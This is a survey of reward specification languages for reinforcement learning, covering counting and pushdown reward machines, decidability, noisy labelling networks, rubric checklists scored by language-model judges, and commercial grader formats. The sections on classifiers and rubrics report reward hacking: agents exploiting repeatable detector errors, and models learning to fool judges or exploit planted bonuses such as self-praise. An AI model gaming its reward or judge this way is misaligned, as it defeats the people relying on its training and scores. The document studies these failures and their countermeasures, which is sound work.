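Using a stack also keeps some questions decidable, a benefit the researchers did not emphasise. Emptiness and equivalence are decidable for simple pushdown machines, as for other deterministic pushdown automata, even without a limit on episode length. Krishnendu Chatterjee and Yaron Velner proved in 2012 that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a machine with one stack has an infinite run with a positive average reward. No algorithm can decide this for machines with two unlimited counters.

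### Events that carry values

Counting automata and pushdown machines still read only named events, each of which either occurs or does not. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) bases its reward machines on a language for checking running software, in which events can carry numbers and text. A specification can require a robot to move south by the same distance it moved north, without listing the possible distances.

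In this notation, the task with A, B and C takes three lines, where `∨` means "or":

```
Main = A<1>;
A<n> = a (A<n+1> ∨ b C<n>);
C<n> = if (n > 1) c C<n-1> else c;
```

After each event, the monitor rewrites the specification into what remains to be done. The agent learns on the product of the environment and all the specifications that can arise. There may be infinitely many such specifications, so Donnelly and colleagues warn that ordinary table-based learning may not converge. They also leave open which questions about these specifications are decidable. A definition that can have and test two unbounded numerical parameters can simulate a two-counter machine, which would make emptiness undecidable.

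For their main experiment, they changed the grid so that A shows the number $N$ once. The agent then has to visit B, C and finally D $N$ times. Their agents learned the task for every $N$ from 1 to 10. Counting automata failed above 3 because the researchers had defined input events only up to that number. Defining more events would have solved this, but each new value would have made the specification longer.

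Donnelly and colleagues underestimate counters in another comparison, where the agent visits A $N$ times and then B, after which it must go to C if $N$ is less than a fixed number $M$, and to D otherwise. They conclude that a counting automaton needs more branches as $M$ grows, because it can test only for zero. But it can count down instead, using the same few states for any $M$. At the first A it adds $M-1$ to the counter, and each later A lowers the counter by one until it reaches zero. When B appears, a counter above zero means that $N$ is less than $M$.

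### A logic without lookahead

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, added arithmetic to temporal logic and removed the operator that made the result undecidable. They started from a logic in which the simple events of LTLf can be replaced with conditions on numbers, text or database records. For example, a warehouse robot may have to come within a distance $r$ of a crate at $(x_o, y_o)$, and the crate must have a certain ID and weigh less than 10:

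$$(x - x_o)^2 + (y - y_o)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; i = \text{"H123"} \;\wedge\; w < 10$$

The original logic also has a lookahead operator, which refers to a variable's value at the next step. A formula can use this operator to require that a variable rise by exactly one, and can combine such requirements to describe the run of a counter machine. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every formula in the logic whether anything satisfies it.

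Olivieri and colleagues argue that rewards do not need lookahead, because the conditions should describe only information available at the current moment. This restriction excludes some plausible rules, such as a limit on how much a robot's speed may change between two steps. A designer could still express that rule by storing the previous speed as another variable.

Without lookahead, a translator can replace each numerical condition with a letter and turn the remaining LTLf formula into a finite automaton. In one of their examples, a car has to stay within a strip of a car park, reach point A and then reach point B. This becomes

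$$\neg F \neg \alpha_1 \wedge F(\alpha_2 \wedge F\alpha_3),$$

where $\alpha_1$ stands for being in the strip and $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ for being near A and B. At each step, a solver for arithmetic formulas determines which letters are true, so nobody has to write a labelling function by hand. The variables must already be available as numbers or other structured data, however, and a camera image would still need outside code or a model to interpret it.

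This restriction makes useful checks possible. Suppose the designer accidentally places point A well outside the strip. The automaton still has a path to success, because it treats $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ as unrelated. If the positions are fixed, a tool can use the solver to find which combinations of letters can be true at once, delete the impossible ones and search the automaton again. This search would find no path, so the tool would report that the task is impossible. This always works if the underlying arithmetic is decidable, as it is for addition and multiplication of real numbers.

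Olivieri and colleagues used the solver to train agents rather than to check formulas in this way. They combined replay from every state of the automaton with hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the place the agent reached as its goal. In the hardest of their four parking tasks, only agents trained with both methods learned to succeed.

### What a fixed episode length changes

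| Specification | Can any events earn the reward? (no limit on episodes) | Memory contents the agent may have to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reward machine | decidable | none |
| Numeric reward machine | decidable | $2^b$ sets for $b$ unordered boxes |
| Counting automaton, $c$ counters | undecidable if $c \geq 2$ | up to $(nm+1)^c$ in $n$ steps |
| Pushdown machine, whole stack | decidable | order $\lvert\Gamma\rvert^{nm(e+1)}$ |
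| Pushdown machine, top $k$ symbols | decidable | order $\lvert\Gamma\rvert^k$ |
| Runtime Monitoring Language | not established | possibly infinite |
| First-order logic without lookahead | decidable if the arithmetic is | none |

In the row for counters, $m$ is the most that one transition can add to a counter. Bester and colleagues rely on this bound to keep the agent's table finite. In an episode of $n$ steps, a counter cannot exceed $nm$, so even an automaton with many counters can reach only finitely many configurations.

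The argument also needs a limit on silent transitions, which the definition allows and which change the counters without an event. If these transitions can form a loop, a two-counter automaton can run an entire program between two steps of the robot, and the episode length does not limit it. The counters in the maze experiment grew far beyond $nm$ because the automaton made many additions per step. A limit on silent transitions, which is a small step budget, restores the bound, and the formula for the stack already includes one as $e$. In the Runtime Monitoring Language, even this may not be enough, because a single event can carry any number.

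If the number of configurations is finite, every question about rewards within an episode is decidable, because a tool can check every configuration. This is practical for a small automaton. One with three states, two counters and 1,000 steps has about three million configurations. A tool can work backwards from the last step to calculate the largest total reward still obtainable from each configuration. That takes about three billion calculations for each possible set of events, and a third counter would raise the number to three trillion. Comparing two versions of the two-counter specification may require examining about nine trillion pairs of configurations.

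With four stack symbols and 1,000 steps, there are about $10^{602}$ possible stacks, too many to list. The standard method for pushdown automata covers episodes of every length, yet it is far better here because it works with pairs of states instead of whole stacks.

When episodes have a fixed length of 1,000 steps, a check for loops that earn unlimited reward always passes, because no loop can do so in that time. But the crate robot that earns 1 for each drop can still collect 500 from a single crate, so the designer has to ask how much a loop can earn before the episode ends. The answer may no longer hold if someone later runs the agent for longer, as Varricchione and colleagues deliberately did in one experiment, training agents on four deliveries and testing them on eight.

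### Analyses in the papers

These researchers mostly analyse specifications to make learning faster. *Reward Machines* computes potentials, Levina and colleagues merge equivalent states, and Varricchione and colleagues propose a test for how much of the stack an agent needs. Olivieri and colleagues come closest to verification by identifying a logic in which it is possible, but they list formal verification of learning as future work.

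None of these papers reports checking whether a specification can be satisfied, whether two versions are equivalent, or whether a loop earns reward without progress, so their experiments would not show what a designer loses by choosing two counters over one stack. The automaton that ChatGPT wrote for Bester and colleagues had finitely many states and no counters, so a tool could have compared it with a hand-written version in a fraction of a second.

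## Reward specifications that call classifiers and language-model judges

A tool can compare two such automata quickly because both read the same named events. The comparison leaves out the labelling function, which decides when those events occur. In a simulated grid, a few lines of code can check whether the robot is on the coffee square. But if a robot with only a camera has to put a cup on a table, its designers usually train a neural network to decide whether "cup on table" is true. If a language model has to answer politely, another language model usually judges the answer. The written specification may still have only three states or ten criteria, but its escape hatch calls a network with up to billions of parameters.

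### What a tool can still prove

Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when a network outputs "cup on table", unless the network has already output "cup broken". A tool can treat each output as an unknown, as it can with any outside function, so anything it proves holds for every possible network.

| Claim | Provable without examining the network |
|---|---|
| The total reward is never above 1 | yes |
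| The robot earns nothing after a report of "cup broken" | yes |
| A rewritten machine gives the same rewards for the same reports | yes |
| The robot earns nothing after breaking the cup | no |
| Some behaviour earns the reward | no |

The theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged also still holds, where "best" means best according to the classifiers' or judges' reports. Even a badly trained network can therefore supply the potential, as long as its output is bounded.

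The fourth claim is about the world, so it depends on the network's errors. A proof can assume that the chance of a wrong report is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The chance of at least one wrong report in $n$ steps is then at most $n\varepsilon$, even if the errors are related. But with $\varepsilon = 2\%$ and $n = 200$, this limit is 400%, which is useless.

### A 2% error rate over 200 steps

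Suppose there is no cup on the table and the detector wrongly reports one on 2% of steps, with errors independent between steps. The probability of no false reports in a 200-step episode is $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%, so about 98% of episodes contain at least one false report. Reducing this to 1% of episodes would require an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

Rare events make matters worse. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. When it reports one, the probability that the report is true is

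$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 65\%.$$

A designer could require two reports in a row, which would cut the chance of a false alarm in 200 steps from 98% to about 7.5%. But that calculation assumes independent errors, and if the network mistakes a bowl for a cup in one image, it will probably do the same in the next.

Repeatable errors are also the ones an agent can learn to exploit. Suppose the robot needs 50 steps to put the cup on the table, the episode ends with the first reward, and $\gamma = 0.99$:

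| Behaviour | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Stand still and wait for a random false report | 0.66 |
| Put the cup on the table, with the same random false reports on the way | 0.74 |
| Walk five steps to a bowl that the network always reports as a cup | 0.95 |

Random errors in a classifier make doing the task less rewarding, though still better than waiting, while a repeatable error can make cheating the best option. A network that is always wrong about 2% of scenes has the same average error rate as one that is wrong at random 2% of the time, but a robot can go to a scene that the first network always gets wrong and stay there. A test on ordinary images measures how often errors occur under ordinary behaviour, but training shifts behaviour towards whatever raises the reward, including errors.

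### Keeping track of a task with uncertain reports

An agent that learns on the product of the environment and the reward machine must know the machine's state, so one wrong report can mislead it for the rest of the episode. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of estimating that state. The first treats the most likely report as fact. The second keeps a probability for each state and updates it with every report, as if the errors were independent. The third estimates the state directly from the agent's whole history.

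The second method can go badly wrong, even though it sounds careful. In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, and it gives one square a 30% chance of containing gold. If the robot digs there $k$ times, the method estimates the chance that it has found gold as $1 - 0.7^k$, which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The true chance is still 30%, because every dig at that square has the same result.

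| Task | Most likely report | Independent updates | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find gold | digs up worthless pyrite and leaves | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs in several places |
| Fetch a package past a traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Clean a kitchen | cleans it | stays outside | cleans it |

The car cannot see the traffic light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely report is always that the car has done nothing wrong. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent cannot check from outside. With independent updates, its estimated probability that a given chore is done rises to 98% after ten steps of waiting.

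These agents received the true rewards during training and used the network only to estimate their progress, so the failures did not require a faulty reward. The whole-history method did nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four test domains. For the three more complex domains, Li and colleagues trained its networks on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour each. But each network predicts the state of one machine, so a designer who changes the task has to train a new network. This loses much of the benefit of reusable named terms.

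Parac and colleagues computed rewards from the uncertain reports. Their agent earns reward when the estimated probability of success rises, and it also has to learn the reward machine from experience. To make this easier, they assumed that the agent always finds out correctly whether an episode ended in success or failure. In one test, where reports were right 80% of the time, the agent learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. Reports that reliable may require a very good sensor. With two coffee machines on 108 squares, the sensor would have to be right on 99.5% of squares for its reports of a coffee machine to be right 80% of the time.

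In another test, all three sensors in a coffee-delivery task were noisy, and the learned machine did better than a hand-written one that was correct for perfect sensors. With the hand-written machine, the estimated probability that the task was finished rose a little at each step, so the episode could end early. A specification that is correct for perfect sensors may therefore need changes to work with noisy ones.

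### Learning the terms from examples

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, gave the agent no true rewards. They trained a network to recognise basic terms, such as "red", "triangle" or "the green box is lifted", from a fixed set of labelled examples. The agent then used the network to compute its own rewards for any reward machine written with those terms.

For a grid with coloured shapes, the data consisted of 5,000 random trajectories of 100 steps. For a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, the researchers steered the arm by hand 350 times. They compared the method with a single network that predicted the rewards for whole tasks directly. That network used the same data and had the advantage of training on the test tasks. The scores below are true rewards:

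| Task | Best example in the data | Learned terms | Whole-task reward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeat that circuit as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

In the robot domain, the agent trained with the whole-task network learned to exploit the network's errors, getting high scores from it but almost no true reward. The learned terms were much more robust to the same kind of training, though not perfectly so, as the last row shows.

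Named terms did better in the comparison, but they were easy cases because a hand-written function had labelled the examples, so each term already had an exact definition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous terms could still lead to unintended behaviour. They also dropped the discount factor from their shaping reward because this worked better in practice, which removed the guarantee that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

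### Checklists scored by a judge model

Terms without exact definitions are normal when the agent is a language model. A common method is to write a checklist, called a rubric, for each prompt and have a judge model decide which criteria the answer meets. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge credits it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

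Suppose the criteria for a question about a child's fever are "gives a safe dose" (weight 5), "lists warning signs" (3) and "is polite" (2). As a formal language, a weighted list like this is even weaker than a finite automaton, because it has no memory. A tool can easily prove that an answer gets at most 0.5 if the judge gives no credit for the dose, but it cannot prove the same limit for every answer with a dangerous dose, because the judge may credit the dose by mistake.

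Rubrics can improve models. According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards* reported relative gains over judges that gave a single overall rating of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on a set of difficult science questions.

But longer training can undo the gains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both this judge and a stronger model that took no part in training regularly graded the small model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

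Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at individual criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and checked them with a panel of three stronger models. The table gives the share of this new credit that all three rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
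|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure has a different denominator from the 39% and 65%, but the rise between those two shows that measuring only before training would have been misleading.

To find out which errors a model exploits first, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the errors themselves. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight experiments the model learned to exploit the bonus. On an instruction-following task, it started soonest with features that already tended to appear in good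 answers:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds in good answers relative to bad ones, early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A certain format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

This is probably because training for good answers also makes such features more common, so the model finds the bonus sooner. Exploiting the bonus also hurt performance. A model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a bonus, but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

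### When the judge is right and the checklist is incomplete

Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

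About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving things out. Listing useful facts is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or bloated. The panel also consists of language models, so it may have its own biases, but its members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

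Rubrics written by language models can contain mistakes. Qin and colleagues wrote tasks that no honest answer could fulfil. One required an exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, based on documents that gave no such figure. A model-written rubric gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, an apparent confusion of a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36.

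Across 150 tasks, such attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 of the hardest tasks, none succeeded against rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims. These success rates are uncertain, because changing only the setup that checked for dishonesty raised one rate from 33% to 76% on the same rubrics and answers.

### Which countermeasures worked

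In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, using a stronger judge during training helped most. The stronger judge gave credit wrongly about one-seventh as many times as the weaker one, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training. With the weaker judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But strong judges are expensive. In Yang and colleagues' study, the independent judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

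Yang and colleagues' cheaper remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. These are the stronger judge's scores, in per cent:

| Training | Highest score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
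| Medical, about half the criteria left out | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria left out | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more, since on science questions even the full rubric's peak score was 10 points higher than the late average with criteria left out.

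That moment does not show in the training judge's score, which keeps rising, but an occasional check by a stronger judge can identify it. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model improved, and in all four main experiments it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

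*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training by simulating how a model might exploit it and revising it to catch the resulting faults. Adding safety instructions to the prompt that generates the rubric did not solve the problem in Qin and colleagues' tests.

### The case for named terms

Many goals, such as politeness, have no exact definition, so a designer who bans learned terms cannot specify them. The realistic alternative is often a single network that scores everything, which failed completely in the *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* experiments. If politeness has its own named term, someone can label a few hundred answers for politeness alone, measure the judge's errors, and replace the judge without changing the rest of the specification. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace more than 53,000 wrongly given credits to recurring causes because each credit was tied to a written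 criterion.

Testing terms one at a time has limits, though. To be 95% confident that a detector's error rate is below 1 in 20,000, a tester needs about 60,000 independent examples without an error. The result applies only to situations like those in the test, so the tester must repeat it as the agent's behaviour changes. Tests on single images also do not show whether errors repeat from one step to the next, which was the problem in the gold and kitchen tasks. Nor can testing the existing terms reveal that the specification lacks a term for factual correctness.

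Designers can reduce the problem by giving the network less to decide. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, about a third of the wrongly given credits came from criteria with two requirements, where the judge gave credit when only one was met. A weighted checklist has no "and" operator, so its writers express the conjunction in English and leave the judge to apply it. A reward machine can combine two separate terms exactly, so in this case a more expressive formal language would reduce reliance on the escape hatch.

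Olivieri and colleagues use arithmetic conditions to do the same for numbers, partly because they think black-box labelling functions are error-prone and make formulas harder to interpret. In the warehouse, the solver could check a crate's weight, and the network would only have to classify whether the crate looks fragile.

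## Whether reward designers accept restricted languages: the record so far

Designers can use a restricted language to reduce the work a network has to do, or they can write the whole reward in Python. There is little direct evidence of which they prefer. A few companies have offered both options side by side, and one user study has compared two simple ways of specifying a task.

### Goals and reward functions in Microsoft's Inkling

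Project Bonsai was Microsoft's platform for training agents to control industrial equipment. In its language, Inkling, a designer could either write a reward function or state goals. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, describe five kinds of goal:

| Goal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `reach` | get a value into a target range as quickly as possible |
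| `drive` | get it into the range quickly and keep it there |
| `avoid` | keep it out of a range |
| `minimize`, `maximize` | push it as low or as high as possible |

A tutorial from Microsoft sets up the same task both ways. An agent decides every 50 days how much stock to order, and should keep the stock between 1,000 and 3,000 units. The reward function is

$$R = \max\left(1 - \frac{|\text{stock} - 2000|}{1000},\; -1\right),$$

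which gives 1 in the middle of the range, 0 at either end and −1 when the stock reaches 4,000. The alternative is a single `drive` goal with the range 1,000 to 3,000.

Inkling's compiler translates goals into a temporal logic, then into an automaton, and finally into a reward based on each value's distance from its target. It also puts distances on a common scale, keeps the reward for each step between −2 and 2, and sets the penalty for failure, all of which designers would otherwise have to tune by hand. If an episode of at most $T$ steps ends in failure at step $t$, the agent receives $-2(T-t)$, the least it could have earned by continuing. The agent therefore cannot gain by failing early to escape further penalties.

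Goals also made results easier to interpret. Bonsai could report how often an agent met each goal and how far it fell short, whereas a total reward means little to someone who does not know what a good total is.

Zhao and Campos trained agents to balance a ball on a plate, fill a tank and control a chemical reactor, among other tasks, and the agents met their goals. They did not compare the goals with hand-written rewards. They proved that every formula in their logic has an automaton, but they did not prove that the behaviour with the highest reward satisfies the formula. A tool could therefore prove something about the goals that is not true of the behaviour the agent learns.

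Inkling allowed some calculation inside a goal. One of Microsoft's sample programs includes a goal to avoid letting the ball roll too far from the centre, and calculates that distance with an ordinary mathematical function. Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 3* adds an obstacle with one more `avoid` line. But designers could not combine goals with a reward function, so anyone who needed one term that the goals could not express had to rewrite the whole specification as code.

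Microsoft ended the project in 2023. Mackie (2023), in *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team*, relays a report that the company wanted to prioritise projects that would earn revenue sooner. Blockworks' *Microsoft Culls Metaverse Team It Created 4 Months Ago* (2023) adds that Bonsai's two co-founders were among those laid off. Neither article attributes the closure to the language, so it is not evidence that designers rejected the language.

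### A user study of goals and rewards

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people without AI expertise can specify a task. Participants watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car, then tried to specify the behaviour both as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking an action while some fact is true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase.

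| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Videos that highlight when facts become false, 5 people | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Scores for facts alone, without actions, 15 people | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

In the main study, participants preferred goals even though they made more mistakes with them. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier, and writing a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward table.

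The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through the video. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. Each task had at most seven facts, and so at most 128 combinations. A planner could have searched these almost instantly and shown that no plan reached the goal. This check would not have caught a wrong reward table, because every table makes some behaviour the best. The participants had no planner, so the study tested a restricted language without one of its main benefits.

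The mistake also suggests that people wanted to describe a sequence of events. A reward machine can express "hold the suitcase, then put it down", which a list of final facts cannot. A somewhat more expressive language might have been easier to use here and still decidable.

Rani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared goals and rewards in this way, and they propose testing reward machines next. Their results do not show what professional reward designers would choose, because the tasks were small and predictable, most participants had never taken an AI course, and neither format let them write ordinary code.

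### Graders for fine-tuning language models

Companies that offer reinforcement fine-tuning let customers train a language model on their own tasks. The customer supplies a grader, which scores each answer and so acts as the reward function. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a small restricted language with two escape hatches:

| Grader | How it produces a score |
|---|---|
| String check | 1 if the answer passes a text comparison, such as matching or containing a reference, otherwise 0 |
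| Text similarity | a standard measure of how closely the answer resembles a reference |
| Score model | another language model judges the answer |
| Python | the customer's own function returns a number |
| Multigrader | a formula combines the scores of other graders |

In OpenAI's example, a model has to extract a name and an email address. A similarity grader scores the name, a string check scores the address, and the reward is `(name + email) / 2`. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, a tool can prove that an answer with the wrong address never earns more than 0.5, regardless of how the similarity measure works.

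Formulas can use basic arithmetic, powers and eight functions, including `min`, `max`, `floor` and `log`, but not loops or memory. With `min(name, email)`, the score is 0 if the email address is wrong, even if the name is right, so a formula can require both items in a way that a weighted checklist can't.

Even in this small language, if scores could take any real value, no tool could always determine whether a formula can reach 0. If a score $x$ is above 0 and at most 1, then $1/x$ can be any number from 1 upwards, and $1/x - \lfloor 1/x \rfloor$ is 0 exactly when $1/x$ is a whole number. By adding the squares of such expressions to the square of a polynomial, an author can write a formula that can reach 0 exactly when the polynomial has a solution in positive whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial. In practice,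 computers store scores with limited precision, which leaves finitely many cases, and customers are far more likely to write an average than a formula like this.

Microsoft's *Run a grader* lists the same five types for its Azure service, and Seekr offers a similar set of mathematical accuracy checks, text comparisons, similarity measures and a language-model judge. Osmosis' *Building Graders* instead has the customer write the grader as a Python class. These lists show which graders providers expected customers to need, but not how often customers chose each type.

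OpenAI is closing its version along with the rest of its self-serve fine-tuning service, so the closure, like Bonsai's, is weak evidence about the grader format. According to OpenAI's schedule, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Graders used only for evaluation were scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026.

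### Language models as reward authors

Language models now write many reward functions. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this began. Text2Reward turned a goal written in English into a Python function, which people helped correct. Eureka, published in 2023 by Ma, Liang and colleagues, added an automatic search in which the model writes several reward functions, tries them in training and revises them based on the results. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This is strong evidence that models can write reward code, but the experts' rewards were also code, so it does not show whether a restricted language would have done better or worse.

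Some later systems add structure to the code. *Progress Reward Model* argues that a reward function for a whole task tends to become highly complex and need human feedback or an extensive search, so it divides the task into short stages and rewards each one separately. In *MLREF* (2026), models reuse modules from one reward in another. A list of stages is close to a reward machine with a Python function in each state, which the general definition from 2018 allows. If a finite automaton controls the transitions between stages, a tool can at least analyse the order of the stages.

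Other researchers have language models write the formal specification itself. Two systems from 2023, nl2spec and NL2TL, translate English into temporal logic. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to generate reward machines. *RM-VLM* (2026) generates them from English task descriptions and connects their events to images.

To find out which form suits models better, researchers would have to give one model the same tasks in both forms and compare the trained agents. Results from neighbouring fields do not answer the question, because the Text2World benchmark for PDDL and DeepMind's Python game simulators covered different tasks.

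The two forms also allow different mistakes. A Python reward can crash, use the wrong unit or reward the same progress repeatedly. A reward machine can also reward the same progress repeatedly, but a tool can detect the loop responsible, as well as a machine with no path to success. Such checks could reduce the training time needed for a search like Eureka's. If a model writes 80 candidates that each need an hour of training, and a tool can detect faults in 20 of them in under a second each, checking first saves about 20 hours of training. With either form, a model can still misunderstand the task and correctly specify the wrong one.

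### The case that designers will keep using Python

Bitcoin's nodes and the Linux kernel can refuse to run a program, but most reward designers run their own code, so nobody else can reject it. Fine-tuning services are an exception, because the provider runs the customer's grader. OpenAI requires a Python grader to be smaller than 256 kilobytes, blocks its network access, and allows it at most two minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory. Within those limits, the function can do anything. The limits were enough to protect OpenAI's machines, which was what it needed, so a provider that runs customers' code may still not restrict the language they write it in.

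Reward shaping is another reason to prefer code. In a navigation example from Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an agent with only a task reward passes too close to a wall, but it swings too far out if it gets too much extra reward for keeping its distance. The designer has to find a balance, usually by adjusting numbers, as in the weighted sums common in robotics simulators. OpenAI likewise advises customers to use scores that rise smoothly as answers improve.

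But this is a reason to add arithmetic, not to adopt a general-purpose language. A formula that only adds and multiplies current values remains decidable, as in the logic without lookahead that Olivieri and colleagues use. Inkling's compiler even generated the arithmetic, but when a designer joins two goals with "and", the combined score is the lower of the two, so progress on the higher-scoring goal earns nothing. The goals that Zhao and Campos describe have a value and a range but no weight, so a designer could not directly make one goal count twice as much as another. Fixed weights would have solved this without loops or memory.

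The claim that models write Python best is plausible, since they have seen far more of it than of any reward language. Instead of putting Python in the reward, a model can write a Python program that prints a reward machine, like the one Bester and colleagues wrote, and a tool can then check the machine. This works only if the machine is small enough to store and does not need values that become known only during training.

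### What could keep them in a restricted language

The structure of a reward machine can speed up learning, an advantage that configuration languages lack. A designer who doesn't care about proofs may still use one to save days of training. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the structure visible to the algorithm, but not necessarily to keep the language decidable. An automaton with two counters also has visible structure, and replay works well on it while the counters stay small. The incentive is weaker still for graders that score a finished answer once, since they have no sequence of steps to reuse.

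Language models may also reduce demand for more features. A model can write a machine with 2,001 states as easily as a program can, so the machine's author has less reason to ask for a counter. But a reviewer still has to understand the machine, and 2,001 states are too many to read. The reviewer could instead read the short program that generated the machine and use a tool to check the machine itself, for example by comparing it with an independently written version.

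An auditor or the maintainers of a shared environment could be stricter hosts than OpenAI. They would want to know what a reward encourages, which a time limit cannot show. The maintainers of a reward library could require every submission to state its largest possible reward and pass a search for loops, much as Kubernetes rejects rules whose estimated worst-case computation is too high. Designers who wanted others to use or trust their work would have a reason to comply, but those who only wanted to train an agent privately would not.

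### Ways to contain an escape hatch

The safest new features are those that a compiler can translate into the old language. Zhao and Campos planned to add "then" and "until" to Inkling, and their logic already had formulas for both. "Reach A then reach B" becomes $F(A \wedge X F B)$, meaning A is eventually true and B is true at some later step. Existing tools can analyse the translation without changes, though the automaton may be much larger. The numeric reward machines of Levina and colleagues follow the same principle by requiring limits on every number.

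When a feature needs outside code, the language can require the author to declare the code's inputs and allowed outputs. OpenAI's format already does part of this. In the earlier example, the grader for the email address receives only that address and the reference, so a tool can prove that changing the name never affects the grader's score. A Python grader receives the model's entire output, so the same proof would require analyzing the function.

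For a score model, the customer declares a range, and OpenAI clips any score outside it. Suppose test results make up 80% of a reward and a judge's style score makes up 20%, each between 0 and 1. An answer that fails every test can then earn at most 0.2. Without a range, a style score of 100 would raise that answer's reward to 20.

The declaration should also cover failures. OpenAI gives 0 when a Python grader crashes or a judge returns something other than a number. That is the worst score on a scale from 0 to 1, but on a scale from −1 to 1, an answer that causes a failure would score higher than one graded below 0. OpenAI asks judges for a fixed output format, which should make non-numeric replies rare. A formula that subtracts a penalty has the same weakness, because a crash in the penalty's code sets the penalty to 0. A tool could detect both problems by checking that no grader's failure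 value can raise the total above what a normal result would give.

A language could also report how much of the reward depends on outside code. Counting lines would be misleading, since a single line can call a large network. A better measure is how far the total can move when only the outside code's output changes:

| Reward, with both scores between 0 and 1 | Largest change the judge can cause |
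|---|---|
| `0.8 * tests + 0.2 * judge` | 0.2 |
| `tests * judge`, all tests passed | 1 |
| `tests * judge`, all tests failed | 0 |
| `judge` | 1 |

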